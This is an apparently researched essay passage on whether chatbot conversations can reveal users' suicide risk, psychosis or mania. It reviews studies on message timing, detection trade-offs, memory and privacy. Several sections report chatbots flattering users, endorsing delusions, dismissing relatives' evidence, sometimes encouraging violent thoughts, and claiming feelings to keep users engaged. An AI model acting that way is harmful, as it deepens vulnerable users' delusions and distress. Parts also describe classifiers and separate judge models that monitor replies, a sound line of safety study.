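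The time of a message is harder to disguise than its wording. A user who writes at 2 a.m. and again at 5 a.m. has slept for at most three hours in between. But message times don't show whether the user slept or lay awake during a gap, or whether they napped the next afternoon.

In Sehgal's study, people with at least moderate depressive symptoms had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the others. The gap was the same in the 90 days before the questionnaire. The researchers did not measure sleep, and they note that insomnia, loneliness, caring for someone or shift work could all explain late-night use. The two groups had almost the same number of conversations (a median of 101 compared with 106), so the amount of chatbot use is a poor indicator of depression.

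The evidence on suicide risk is weaker still. One study in the review by Kim and colleagues followed 26 young adults with past suicide attempts and found no significant link between suicidal episodes and texting at night or writing about sleep, though a study that small could easily have missed a modest link. In a larger study, 2,881 medical interns wore wristbands that recorded their sleep and steps, but these data did not improve the prediction of suicidal thoughts. Message times are unlikely to do better than measured sleep.

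Mania may be different, because it reduces the need for sleep. A man who used to log off at eleven and now writes long, excited messages until four shows a more specific sign of it than someone who has always chatted at night. None of these studies tested whether mania could be detected from chatbot logs.

### Identical messages from two people

A novelist trying out a character's voice could type exactly the same messages as a person in danger who means every word. Both might write in the first person about being a burden and not wanting to wake up tomorrow, without the novelist saying that the messages are fiction.

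If a novelist and a person in danger send a chatbot the same messages, a detector that reads only the text must treat them the same way. It will either raise a false alarm about the novelist or miss the person in danger. An experienced psychiatrist who read only the transcripts couldn't tell them apart either.

The number of unavoidable errors depends on what share of the people who send such messages are in danger. If 100 people type this exact conversation, and 30 are in danger while 70 are writing fiction, flagging everyone produces 70 false alarms and flagging no one misses 30 people. Flagging half of them at random would, on average, miss 15 people and produce 35 false alarms, or 50 errors in total. If p is the share in danger, no rule can average fewer errors per person than the smaller of p and 1 − p, which here is 0.3.

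A better model can therefore remove errors that come from misreading a text, but not errors that arise because people at different levels of risk write the same text. In those cases, it can at most estimate the 30% correctly. That estimate is still useful, because a company that considers missing someone at risk much worse than a false alarm might reasonably decide to act at 30%.

Two transcripts can differ and still not show which person is at greater risk, if none of the differences are related to danger. Real conversations are hardly ever identical, and nobody else could have produced Rottenberg's 1,800 pages. Longer conversations usually do help. A novelist who keeps writing, for example, will eventually mention a chapter or an editor.

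Many users also give a chatbot little information about their mental health. In Sehgal's study, people with at least moderate depressive symptoms typically had about nine conversations in each month that they used ChatGPT, and 5.7% of their conversations concerned mental health, or roughly one every two months.

### What would help to separate them

The limit applies only to the information the detector has, so the chatbot can try to get more, most simply by asking. Suppose it asks all 100 people whether these are their own feelings. Of the 30 in danger, 24 say yes, and 5 of the 70 writers stay in character and also say yes. Flagging everyone who says yes would miss 6 people in danger and produce 5 false alarms, or 11 errors instead of at least 30. These numbers are invented, and the benefit disappears if people in danger deny that the feelings are their own.

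Research supports asking people, at least when they are willing to answer. In one study from the review by Kim and colleagues, 102 young adults recruited in an emergency department regularly answered questions on their phones and wore a wristband. Their answers predicted suicidal thoughts the next day with an AUROC of 0.84. The wristband data alone had an AUROC of 0.56, and adding them to the answers did not improve the prediction. The participants had agreed to answer questions for research, so users who fear consequences may be less candid.

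How people answer can matter too. *Detection of Suicidal Ideation in Clinical Interviews for Depression* covers 305 interviews in which clinicians asked about suicide directly. Words such as pronouns and prepositions made up about 19% of the answers from people judged not suicidal and more than 42% of the answers from those at risk, probably because many people in the first group simply said no, while the others had something to explain.

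A chatbot can also ask about suicidal thoughts while a person is having them. Kim and colleagues cite research in which periods of intense suicidal thinking lasted only one to three hours on average. A relative who calls once a week will usually miss these periods, and a therapist's question at a scheduled appointment may come too early or too late. But because a person's state can change this quickly, a reassuring answer to a chatbot can also stop being true within hours.

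Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read Rottenberg's log for NPR, would have asked what the suicidal thoughts had been like that day, when the first one came, and what had happened just before it. She would also have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist. The answers could have revealed what set off the thoughts and how strong they were, which Rottenberg's messages often left out.

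Memory of earlier chats could show that the novelist has been drafting the same book since spring, or that a user who now writes about being watched used to write mostly about football. Sehgal and colleagues note that a person's messages can look ordinary one at a time while a pattern is visible across a history. To detect such changes, a system would need that history and a method for analyzing it. The history would not carry over if the user opened a second account.

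Voice input would restore some of what typing removes, including tone, pace and hesitation. Patients with schizophrenia, for instance, tend to pause longer than other people when they speak. But if the system converts speech to text before a detector checks it, most of this is lost, and the words alone may not be enough. *Acoustic and language analysis of speech for suicidal ideation among US veterans* compared recordings from veterans with and without suicidal thoughts, and found no significant differences in their language after correcting for the number of comparisons. The recordings averaged only 71 words, about as long as a chatbot message might be.

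In *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026), models detected depression better from transcripts of both the patient and the clinician than from transcripts of either one alone. But the clinician could see the patient and may have responded to things that never appeared in the patient's words. A text chatbot's replies cannot contain that kind of information because it cannot see the user.

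### Where the text misleads

A detector that takes fiction literally will flag novelists and people playing games, but one that ignores anything inside a role-play could have ignored Rottenberg, who told real things about herself to Harry, a role she had given the chatbot. It is more useful to judge whether users are speaking as themselves, though people who are unsure how much they want to reveal may blur this on purpose.

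A shared account mixes two people's messages. If a father works night shifts and his teenage daughter uses the same account after school, the log may seem to show one person who is awake at all hours and miserable about exams. The system might flag this combined pattern even though it fits neither of them, or treat the daughter's worst week as normal because her father's cheerful messages surround it.

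Even a sincere user gives only one side of a story. A woman who writes that her husband is secretly tracking her phone may be describing abuse, or she may be developing a persecutory delusion. A chatbot that assumes the wrong one could leave a victim without help or strengthen a false belief. A friend could look at the phone, or might know that the husband moved out a year ago. But relatives have their own interests, and if the husband is tracking her, he should not be asked whether she seems unwell.

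## A chatbot is part of the conversation it would have to judge

If the brother in the example says he has found a flaw in physics, his sister can show the claim to a friend who teaches physics, and she can see that no government agents have come to the house. The chatbot may have spent weeks helping him develop the theory. If someone then asks it whether he is losing touch with reality, it has to judge from a conversation in which it wrote much of the text.

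Each time a user sends a message, the language model receives the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, and generates the next reply. If an earlier reply described a user's theory as promising, that praise is part of the input.

Agreement is good evidence for an idea only if a wrong idea probably wouldn't have received it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 1,000 theories like the brother's is right, and that a physicist endorses 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. A right theory is then 18 times as likely as a wrong one to get the physicist's endorsement, which raises the chance that the brother is right from 0.1% to about 1.8%. If a chatbot endorses 90% of the right theories and 80% of the wrong ones, its endorsement raises the chance only to about 0.11%. Asking the same chatbot again adds even less, because its first endorsement is now part of what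 it responds to. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), on psychosis associated with AI, is named for this situation, in which a chatbot reinforces a user's beliefs and nobody challenges them.

Relatives aren't always independent either. Someone close to a person with a delusion can come to share it, which psychiatrists call folie à deux. But a relative who doubts their own judgment can usually ask someone who hasn't heard the person's claims.

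### What the logs of 19 users contain

The most detailed evidence on what chatbots contribute comes from the 19 users in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The researchers found them through a survey about harm from chatbots and through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel harmed by chatbots. They left out logs with no sign of delusions, so the results can't show how common such conversations are.

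The team defined 28 codes, such as "the user demonstrates delusional thinking", and used a Google language model to apply them because 391,562 messages were too many to read closely. For each code, the model read a message and the three before it and gave a score from 0 to 10. A score of 7 or more usually counted as a match, but the codes about harm required at least 9.

The team then had three people code each of 560 messages. The model agreed with the majority 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.566, compared with 0.613 among the people themselves. This is moderate agreement on a difficult task. The model missed few matches, but the human majority confirmed only 61% of those it reported.

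Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the average user's messages, and the chatbots endorsed delusions in about 29% of their own. Markers of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, appeared in more than 80% of chatbot messages (more than 70% according to a figure caption in the same paper). That figure may overstate the problem, because the markers include encouraging the user and summarizing what the user has just said, both of which are common in harmless conversations. The researchers had no logs from unharmed users for comparison.

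The figures on violence call for even more caution. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases, according to the paper's summary. Another passage gives 17%, possibly a mix-up with the 16.7% of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence. Two researchers checked the users' messages by hand, but when raters checked ten chatbot messages that the model had labeled as encouraging violence, a majority agreed with the label on only three. Only two of the 19 users had five or more messages with violent thoughts, so the figure mostly describes those two people.

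One user came to believe, based on a chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics, that they had found a way to see into the future. When the user decided to notify space agencies, the chatbot responded with flattery. Another user brought outside evidence into a conversation about AI sentience, including articles and accounts from people they knew. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something others had tried to suppress. A friend's objection may therefore do little good if the user asks the chatbot to judge it.

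For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. The participants often began by using the chatbot for practical tasks, such as creative work, and some came to treat it as an "intellectual authority". Some also lost sleep or money, or strained their relationships, all of which people close to them might notice.

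### How earlier replies affect later ones

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the logs of 19 users from the same project to estimate how much each side influenced the other. They labeled every message as endorsing a delusion or not, and then modeled the chance that the next message would endorse one:

log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + influence of the speaker's own earlier messages + influence of the other side's earlier messages

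Each delusional message increases the influence, which then decays exponentially. The half-life is the number of the affected speaker's turns it takes for the influence to halve.

| Whose earlier messages affect whom | Average increase in log-odds | Equivalent to multiplying the odds by | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's on the chatbot | 1.09 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| User's on the user | 0.39 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
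| Chatbot's on the user | 0.38 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| User's on the chatbot | 0.24 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect faded within a turn or so. Over the whole conversation, the chatbot's own delusional messages had the largest total effect on its later ones. A model fitted the logs much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user.

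These estimates show which messages tend to follow which, but don't prove that one caused the other. A conversation that stays on the same subject for an hour will contain many similar messages from both sides, even if neither side influences the other. The labeling model's input also included the three preceding messages, which may have made neighboring labels more alike.

An experiment with simulated users gives better evidence of cause. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play people with one of five vulnerabilities, including depression, psychosis and mania. Each simulated user also had one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a belief. The researchers ran all 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten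 turns. Another model scored how concerning each chatbot reply was.

Scores rose with the number of turns, most steeply for psychosis and mania. The conversations fell into four types:

- Low risk: scores hardly rose at all.
- Gradual escalation: scores built up turn by turn.
- Early escalation: scores rose after the first turn and stayed high.
- Recovery: scores rose and then came down again.

Some of the rise is probably due to the study's design. The simulated user was instructed to steer the chatbot toward a failure, and the conversation ended when the simulated user judged that it had succeeded. But the researchers also replaced the first seriously concerning reply in each of 482 conversations with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale than in copies that kept the original reply.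 The effect is small, but it shows that a chatbot's own words can make its later replies worse.

The model's scores for the replies correlated only moderately with the clinicians' ratings (0.49), though the clinicians agreed less with each other (0.41). One of the lead researchers works for Microsoft, which makes a competing chatbot and paid for the clinicians' ratings.

Earlier replies in a conversation can affect a chatbot even if it didn't write them. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models 589 excerpts from the real conversations of 18 users who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. Each model received the conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. The researchers scored this reply but did not add it to the conversation, so every model received the same history.

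The newer models did better than the original chatbots. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviors at a rate of 15.6%, compared with 86.2% in the original replies. Much of this gap exists because the researchers chose excerpts from conversations in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. When they reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, its rate was only 50.3%.

Longer histories made the replies worse. With 350 earlier messages added, the models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Adding 100 messages increased delusional behaviors by about four percentage points, even after controlling for how often earlier replies contained the same behavior. These models had not taken part in the original conversations, so a company cannot remove the problem just by switching models partway through.

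Models differ in how well they respond after such a history. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a conversation with a simulated user who believed reality was a computer simulation, comparing replies to the first message with replies after 50 and 116 turns. 404 Media reported that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini had the highest risk scores and the lowest safety scores.

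Even a model that recognizes the danger may not advise the user to talk to it less. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day, from a fictional user who was slipping into psychosis and growing suspicious of AI. By day 21, GPT-5.1 Instant was consistently describing his state in clinical terms, but it never suggested taking a break from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested a break on day 3, which the researchers considered too early. They ran the script only once per model, so another run might have gone differently.

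### Monitoring the chatbot instead of the user

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, propose that companies monitor what the chatbot does and make no attempt to infer the user's state. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, built a system that checks each reply for eight behaviors that could plausibly contribute to psychological harm:

- claiming to be conscious
- claiming to have had a human life, such as a childhood
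- claiming to have a body
- claiming to have emotions
- asking the user to stay or come back for the chatbot's own sake
- presenting itself as a replacement for human relationships
- promising to agree with the user whatever the evidence
- helping the user invade someone else's privacy

A small classifier first picks out suspicious replies, and a large language model confirms or rejects them. The team trained the classifier on artificial conversations and tested the whole system on replies that a person had labeled. Averaged over the eight behaviors, the system's positive predictive value was 0.86 and its sensitivity was 0.76. The positive predictive value could be lower in everyday use, because these behaviors are rarer there than in the test set.

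The system flagged 14.9% of chatbot replies in the DelusionEval conversations, compared with 1.5% in a random sample of ordinary chats. When a reply in the DelusionEval conversations showed one of the flagged behaviors, the next reply was between 3.6 and 7.3 times as likely as usual to show the same one, depending on the behavior. (The researchers left out privacy violations because there were too few.) This pattern fits the finding by Mehta and colleagues that chatbots tend to continue what they have started.

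This approach lets a company change how its chatbot behaves without deciding whether anyone is ill, and a false alarm about a reply doesn't lead to a worrying phone call to someone's parents. The system also needs much less access to what users write.

But a flag doesn't show whether the user is suicidal, psychotic or well. When a chatbot claims to miss its users, one person may laugh and another may rearrange their life around it. Akpinar and colleagues warn that flags are not evidence of harm to any individual and that nobody should use them to judge particular users.

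The absence of flags is just as uninformative. When Sophie Rottenberg wrote that she planned to kill herself, ChatGPT urged her to reach out to someone. That reply contains none of the eight behaviors, so the system would have flagged nothing when she was most open about her plans. It could also miss much of what happens to the brother in the example. Telling him that his theory will change physics would count only if the chatbot also promised to keep agreeing regardless of the evidence. Companies could add more behaviors, including endorsing delusions, but they would still be measuring the chatbot's behavior.

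### Using a separate model as the judge

One reply to the independence argument is that a company can have a second model judge the transcript instead of the chatbot, much as Anthropic already runs a separate classifier over conversations with Claude. Allan Brooks's case suggests that a model from outside the conversation can help, since Gemini helped him leave a delusional spiral that it had played no part in.

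A separate model can judge the conversation somewhat more independently. It has no earlier claims of its own to repeat, and developers can instruct it to assess the user's state instead of continuing a pleasant conversation. The user also can't argue with it directly. *AI Psychosis* (2026) offers some support for combining assessment with conversation. It found that chatbots amplified users' delusion-related language much less when their replies took into account a running score of that language.

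The second model may still make the same mistakes as the first, especially if the same company trained both. Weilnhammer and colleagues mostly used Claude models to play the users and score the replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got an average score of 1.02, where 1 is the best possible. When GPT-5 did both instead, the score rose to 1.9, which was still the lowest of any chatbot in the study. Part of the increase may have come from GPT-5 playing a more difficult user. But the result is a good reason to use a judge from a different company, or at least to check one judge against another.

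A model that took no part in a conversation may still be affected by it, since Moore and colleagues found that such models behaved worse when they received more of the conversation. Those models were writing the next reply, however, and a model instructed to assess the conversation might be less affected by the earlier messages. None of these studies tested that directly. In some of its reasoning before replying, one model, Qwen3.5, justified going along with the user by treating the conversation as creative writing or role-play. A judge could likewise read a long exchange about an awakening AI and wrongly conclude that both sides were writing a story.

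One way to protect the judge from the chatbot's flattery is to show it only the user's messages, but this also removes information needed to understand the user. "Yes, tonight" could be an answer to a question about dinner or about suicide. Showing the judge only a few recent messages limits the influence of a long history, but may hide the point at which the user began to believe a story. One of the 19 users started out writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of a character.

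A separate model can also check some factual claims. It may find the error in the brother's physics faster than his sister could, and it has no reason to spare his feelings. That would show the theory is wrong, but people can be wrong about physics without being ill. Judging whether he is ill would require knowing how firmly he believes the theory, whether he can still consider that he might be mistaken, and how the belief is affecting his life. Mehta and colleagues point out that their labels describe a message's content, not the writer's conviction, distress or clinical state, and they consider their system unsuitable for diagnosis, triage or screening.

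Private facts are even harder to check. A second model judging the same transcript can look up a physics paper, but it has no more information than the first model about whether the brother slept last night or has stopped answering his friends.

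## How a system can detect change across messages and weeks

Escalation is a change over days or weeks from a person's baseline, meaning how that person usually writes and behaves. For example, one user might have written things like "I can't see the point of any of this" for three years, while another might write it after months of asking only about recipes and train times. Both may need a kind reply, but only the second user's message departs from their baseline.

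A plain statement of suicidal intent calls for a response whatever the person wrote before, and a system can recognize it without a baseline. But the brother in the example could get worse every day for a month without sending one message that would alarm a stranger.

Some people are already at risk when a system first encounters them. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) describes a competition in which even the comparison users had some risk. For them, early detection means finding when they cross a threshold that justifies doing more.

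A system can look for escalating risk by scoring each message, reading a whole conversation, carrying notes from one conversation to the next, or comparing a person with their own past.

### Scoring each message

The simplest detector scores every message and flags any whose score passes a threshold. This needs little computation and no stored history, and it can be enough for a message as plain as Sophie Rottenberg's in November.

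Scoring each message separately fails when a message's meaning depends on the messages around it. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) presents 13,312 excerpts from public Telegram groups about suicide, written by 1,406 users, with risk labels that experts checked. Some risk signals were explicit, but others made sense only after several turns. Lowering the threshold for flagging a message would catch more of the ambiguous ones, but it would also flag many harmless messages that use the same words.

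### Reading a whole conversation

A detector can instead read each new message together with everything before it in the same conversation. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, describe a system of this kind from July 2026, which works in three steps:

1. A small classifier reads the user's latest message and all the earlier turns, and labels the message as safe, a self-harm risk or a risk of harm to others. The researchers tuned it to miss as little as possible.
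2. If the classifier flags the message, a larger model (GPT-5-chat) checks whether the risk is real and current. It rejects figures of speech, academic discussion and accounts of past events with no sign of present danger.
3. If the larger model confirms the risk, the system gives the chatbot instructions for its reply. When the signal is ambiguous, they tell it to ask for clarification before doing anything stronger.

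The team tested the system on 662 conversations between simulated users and two chatbots. Five psychologists labeled the conversations, with at least three reading each one. A conversation counted as risky if any of them saw risk in any turn, and 499 met that standard. Against these labels, the system had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 85%. The instructions also raised the estimated chance that a psychologist would judge the response to a risky conversation appropriate, from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat and from 28% to 88% for the open model Qwen3.5-27B.

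On average, the system first flagged risk 1.9 turns after the first psychologist did. The median delay was zero, so a minority of conversations with much longer delays raised the average. The psychologists sometimes disagreed about when risk first appeared, and when they did, they were about two turns apart on average.

Performance did not drop in longer conversations, but every conversation in the test had fewer than 50 turns, while Rottenberg's log ran to nearly 1,800 pages. Simulated users may also reveal their state more consistently than real people do, and nobody has yet tested the system on real users. Most of the researchers work for Sword Health, which paid for the study. The system also assesses each conversation from scratch, and Areias and colleagues list tracking risk across repeated conversations as future work.

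A system can give its detector some history by supplying summaries of earlier sessions. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of real conversations from a mental health app, did this with a language model that looked for missed suicide risk. The model received the summaries as background but had to judge only the current session, including how it began, developed and ended.

### Carrying notes between conversations

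In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries for ChatGPT, which are short, factual notes about things a user said earlier that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. If a user says on Monday that they want to die, then opens a new chat on Thursday with a request that would otherwise look routine, a note about Monday's chat can make ChatGPT respond more cautiously.

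OpenAI says it keeps the summaries only "for a limited time" but doesn't say how long. ChatGPT is supposed to use them only when relevant to a serious safety concern, and never for general personalization. Mental health experts helped decide when the system should write a summary and how long it should affect replies.

The company reports these improvements in how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in difficult test cases:

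| Type of test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI published no starting rates, so these figures don't show how often ChatGPT now responds safely. A 50% improvement could mean that the share of responses meeting the standard rose from 20% to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI had also changed the model's training, so the gains don't show how much the notes contributed.

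The summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary can affect later conversations in which the user never said anything similar.

Even an accurate note about a user can become misleading when their condition changes. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for chatbots with memory, includes a user with a documented history of anxiety who now sleeps little without feeling tired and talks "a mile a minute". These are possible signs of mania, but a chatbot that relies on that history may treat them as more anxiety. In another scenario, a chatbot recalls that it once reassured the user and plays down the user's six weeks of waking up heavy and unmotivated.

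OpenAI's summaries would probably not help the brother. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so a month of sleepless nights and a growing theory about the government would not lead to a summary unless he also talked about hurting himself or someone else.

### Comparing a person with their own past

To notice the brother's change, a system would need information about what he was like before. It could record when he usually writes, how much and about what, and then look for departures from that pattern, which is closest to what his sister does.

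The best-known attempt to detect such changes in written text used Facebook posts. In *Detecting relapse in youth with psychotic disorders*, Birnbaum, Ernala and colleagues (2019) collected 52,815 posts from 51 young patients who had each returned to the hospital with a relapse at least once. They labeled the month before each of these hospital stays a relapse month and all other months healthy. In relapse months, patients used more words about anger and death, swore more and wrote less about work and friends. They also posted more between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m.

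The team then trained a model only on healthy months, so that it would flag any month that looked unusual. It flagged 35 of 49 relapse months, a sensitivity of 71%, but also 45 of 72 healthy months it had not seen before. Its specificity was therefore only 38%, and 44% of its flags were correct. (The paper gives the sensitivity as 38% and the specificity as 71%, because it treats healthy months as the positive cases.)

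Some of the 45 false alarms may have been real warnings. The researchers had medical records for 20 of those months, and in 18 of them the patient had psychotic symptoms that did not lead to a hospital stay. But the researchers did not check the healthy months that the model left unflagged, which might have looked much the same because many patients with a psychotic illness have some symptoms between relapses.

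The study also only partly compared each patient with their own past. The researchers call the predictions personalized, but they seem to have trained the model on healthy months pooled from all the patients. Such a model could flag someone who has always posted at 3 a.m. as unusual even if their behavior hasn't changed.

Later work has mostly used data from phones and watches instead of posts. *Using AI to Detect Psychosis Relapse* (Ghelfi, Healy and colleagues, 2026) found only ten studies, seven of which drew on two groups of patients. Sensitivity ranged from 25% to 77% in the studies that reported it, excluding one with only seven patients. Only about 6% of the flags from the model that reached 77% were correct. Models fitted to individual patients did best, but few results have been replicated. One such model, which used smartwatch data from those seven patients, had a sensitivity of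 99%, which fell to 85% in a separate group of 30.

Most flags are false alarms because relapse is rare. *Biomarkers for Predicting Clinical Deterioration in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders*, a review from May 2026, cites a study of smartphone data in which unusual behavior was 108% more frequent in the 30 days before a relapse than in stable periods. In the patient group behind that study, only 3.7% of the data came from periods close to a relapse. If unusual behavior is about twice as common in those periods, then only around 7% of it happens in them, and the rest might be due to holidays, colds or new jobs.

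Researchers have studied other illnesses in similar ways. *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions*, a review from July 2026, reports that in bipolar disorder, patients' own mood ratings combined with call, text and movement data closely tracked how active the illness was. In *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images*, Birnbaum, Norel and colleagues (2020) analyzed 3.4 million Facebook messages from 223 people, sent up to 18 months before a first hospital stay. Their models distinguished people with schizophrenia or mood disorders from healthy volunteers, but did not identify when someone began to get worse.

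None of the ten relapse studies used chatbot conversations, where a baseline may be harder to establish. People with depressive symptoms in Sehgal's study typically had about nine conversations a month, so a two-week warning period might contain only four or five. The system has no baseline for a new user, and its baseline is misleading if the person was already unwell when they opened the account. A system that keeps updating its baseline can also adapt to a slow decline and, by the third month of a first psychotic episode, treat sleeping four hours a night as normal.

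### Combining weak signals

No single one of these changes means much, so a system has to combine them. Take 0.15% as the starting probability, the share of users who, by OpenAI's estimate, show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning in a given week. Suppose that the system finds five signals, each three times as likely in people at risk as in everyone else. If the signals are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by three for each one:

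odds after five signals = (0.0015 ÷ 0.9985) × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 ≈ 0.365

Odds of 0.365 correspond to a probability of 0.365 ÷ 1.365, or about 27%.

| Independent signals found | Probability of being at risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15% |
| 1 | 0.45% |
| 2 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 10.8% |
| 5 | 26.7% |

Five signals that would each be negligible alone have made the risk about 180 times as likely. But the calculation works only if finding one signal doesn't make the others more likely, either among people at risk or among people not at risk.

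Suppose a neighbor's loud party keeps a user awake. The user writes at 3 a.m., makes typing errors, complains of exhaustion, snaps at the chatbot and mentions canceling lunch. Each of these signals might be three times as likely in people at risk, but only because bad nights are three times as common among them. Given that the user had a bad night, the typing errors and the canceled lunch add no further evidence of risk. All five signals multiply the odds by three at most, so the probability rises to 0.45%. A system that treated them as independent would report 27%, about 60 times too high.

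Bad nights spread over two weeks are better evidence than five effects of one bad night, but they can also share a cause, such as a newborn. A signal with a different origin helps more. If the user has also stopped seeing friends for reasons unrelated to sleep, and that too is three times as likely in people at risk, the probability rises to 1.3%. An outside observer such as the sister can often supply this kind of signal, because what she sees at home doesn't come from the same messages.

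Akpinar and colleagues found that the risky chatbot behaviors they monitored in real conversations often appeared together in the same reply, so three flags may all come from one reply.

Real signals may also be weaker than the ones in this example. In Sehgal's study, the share of conversations that took place late at night was about 1.5 times as large among people with depressive symptoms as among others. Five independent signals of that strength would raise the probability from 0.15% to only about 1.1%.

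### Flagging early or flagging correctly

Waiting for more signals usually makes a flag more reliable, but it leaves less time to help. Researchers have studied this trade-off since 2017 in eRisk, a yearly competition on detecting mental health risks from what people write online. *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* (2018) describes the first competition, in which the organizers released another portion of each person's posts every week, oldest first. After each release, a team could label a person "depressed" or "not depressed", or wait another week, and it could not change a label once it had given one.

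The original score, called ERDE (early risk detection error), charges a system for errors and for delay, so lower is better. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) gives the formula. Missing a depressed person costs 1, and in 2017 a false alarm cost about 0.13. A correct alert after reading k posts costs:

delay cost = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k − o))

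Here o is a deadline, for example 50 posts. The penalty for a correct alert is almost 0 after 40 posts, 0.5 after 50, and almost 1 after 60, about the same as for never detecting the risk.

These penalties reflect a choice about which errors matter, and they can reward strange behavior. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 102 of 909 Reddit users were depressed. Several entries flagged every user and scored 0.10 with the deadline at 50, slightly better than the 0.11 scored by an entry that found only 1% of the depressed users. The best entries scored 0.03. Since 2019 the organizers have also used a measure that multiplies accuracy by speed and penalizes delay more gradually.

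The most accurate eRisk entry in 2025 identified 94% of the depressed users, and 77% of the users it flagged were depressed. It typically needed only eight of a user's discussion threads. eRisk counts a detection as early if the system has read little text. Each user has one fixed label, depressed or not, with no date for when the depression began. The depressed users' threads covered more than four years on average, so the eight threads might come from long before the person became ill. eRisk therefore tests how quickly a system can identify depressed people, but provides little evidence about whether it can notice someone getting worse.

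Chiu (2026), in *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2*, tried to reduce false alarms by requiring three confident rounds in a row before the system raised an alert. On 179 users, 20 of them depressed, this produced 16 false alarms, compared with 17 when one confident round was enough. A more cautious version with a higher threshold at the start typically waited until round 14 instead of round 6. It had 13 false alarms and missed two depressed users instead of three, but its ERDE score, which penalizes late alerts, was about twice as bad.

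Waiting longer would not have removed all the false alarms, because nine users who were not depressed scored above 0.90 throughout. The two whose scores Chiu plotted wrote with empathy about depression, and the system could not tell them from depressed users. Each new post repeated the same misleading signal, much as the typing errors all reflected the same bad night.

The trade-off was also severe in the Facebook study. When Birnbaum's team compared relapse months with one-month healthy periods, an early version of the model caught 65% of relapses but wrongly flagged 53% of healthy periods. With three-month healthy periods, it wrongly flagged 10% of them but caught only 4% of relapses.

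A system can sometimes ask a question instead of waiting. *eRisk 2026* includes a task in which systems interview simulated people about depression, and *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (2026) lists two measures for the task that account for delay. In a trial of the task the year before, teams' average interviews ranged from about 7 to 31 messages. A question does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, so a chatbot can reasonably ask one at a much lower probability of risk than would justify telling another person.

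### What a memory of distress costs in privacy

A system that combines clues to find risk can also discover secrets the same way. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tested six memory systems on 288 invented cases. In each case, the facts that would reveal something sensitive were spread over several conversations, none of which revealed it alone. All six systems led to answers that combined the facts. A user who mentions a clinic one week and a canceled trip the next may not expect anyone to connect them.

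The four designs require different amounts of storage. A detector that reads only the current conversation needs no lasting record, and safety summaries need one only for people who have said something worrying. A personal baseline needs a record of the ordinary behavior of all users, most of whom will never be at risk. A company could limit this record to numbers, such as the usual hours of use, but message times alone can reveal that someone works nights or has a new baby.

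Users also have limited control. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that a temporary chat stays out of the user's history, but ChatGPT may still draw on earlier conversations for safety. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* confirms that switching off memory does not switch off the safety features. This is reasonable, because someone planning to harm themselves could otherwise disable the protection with one setting. But neither page explains how users can read, correct or delete a safety summary about themselves.

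Deleting even ordinary memories is complicated. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat may not delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it, and that the company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. In a post about The New York Times's demands for user data, OpenAI says it removes deleted chats within 30 days unless it has to keep them for legal or security reasons. Any lasting record of someone's mental health crises could also become evidence in a custody dispute or leak in a security breach.

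These risks can make detection less accurate. Ghelfi and colleagues cite interviews in which some people with psychosis felt uneasy about continuous monitoring, especially of their location. If chatbot users fear what a company stores about them, those with the most to hide may be the first to stop disclosing it, much as some patients in Glasgow and Melbourne hid early warning signs from staff.

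## How accurately current models recognize risk

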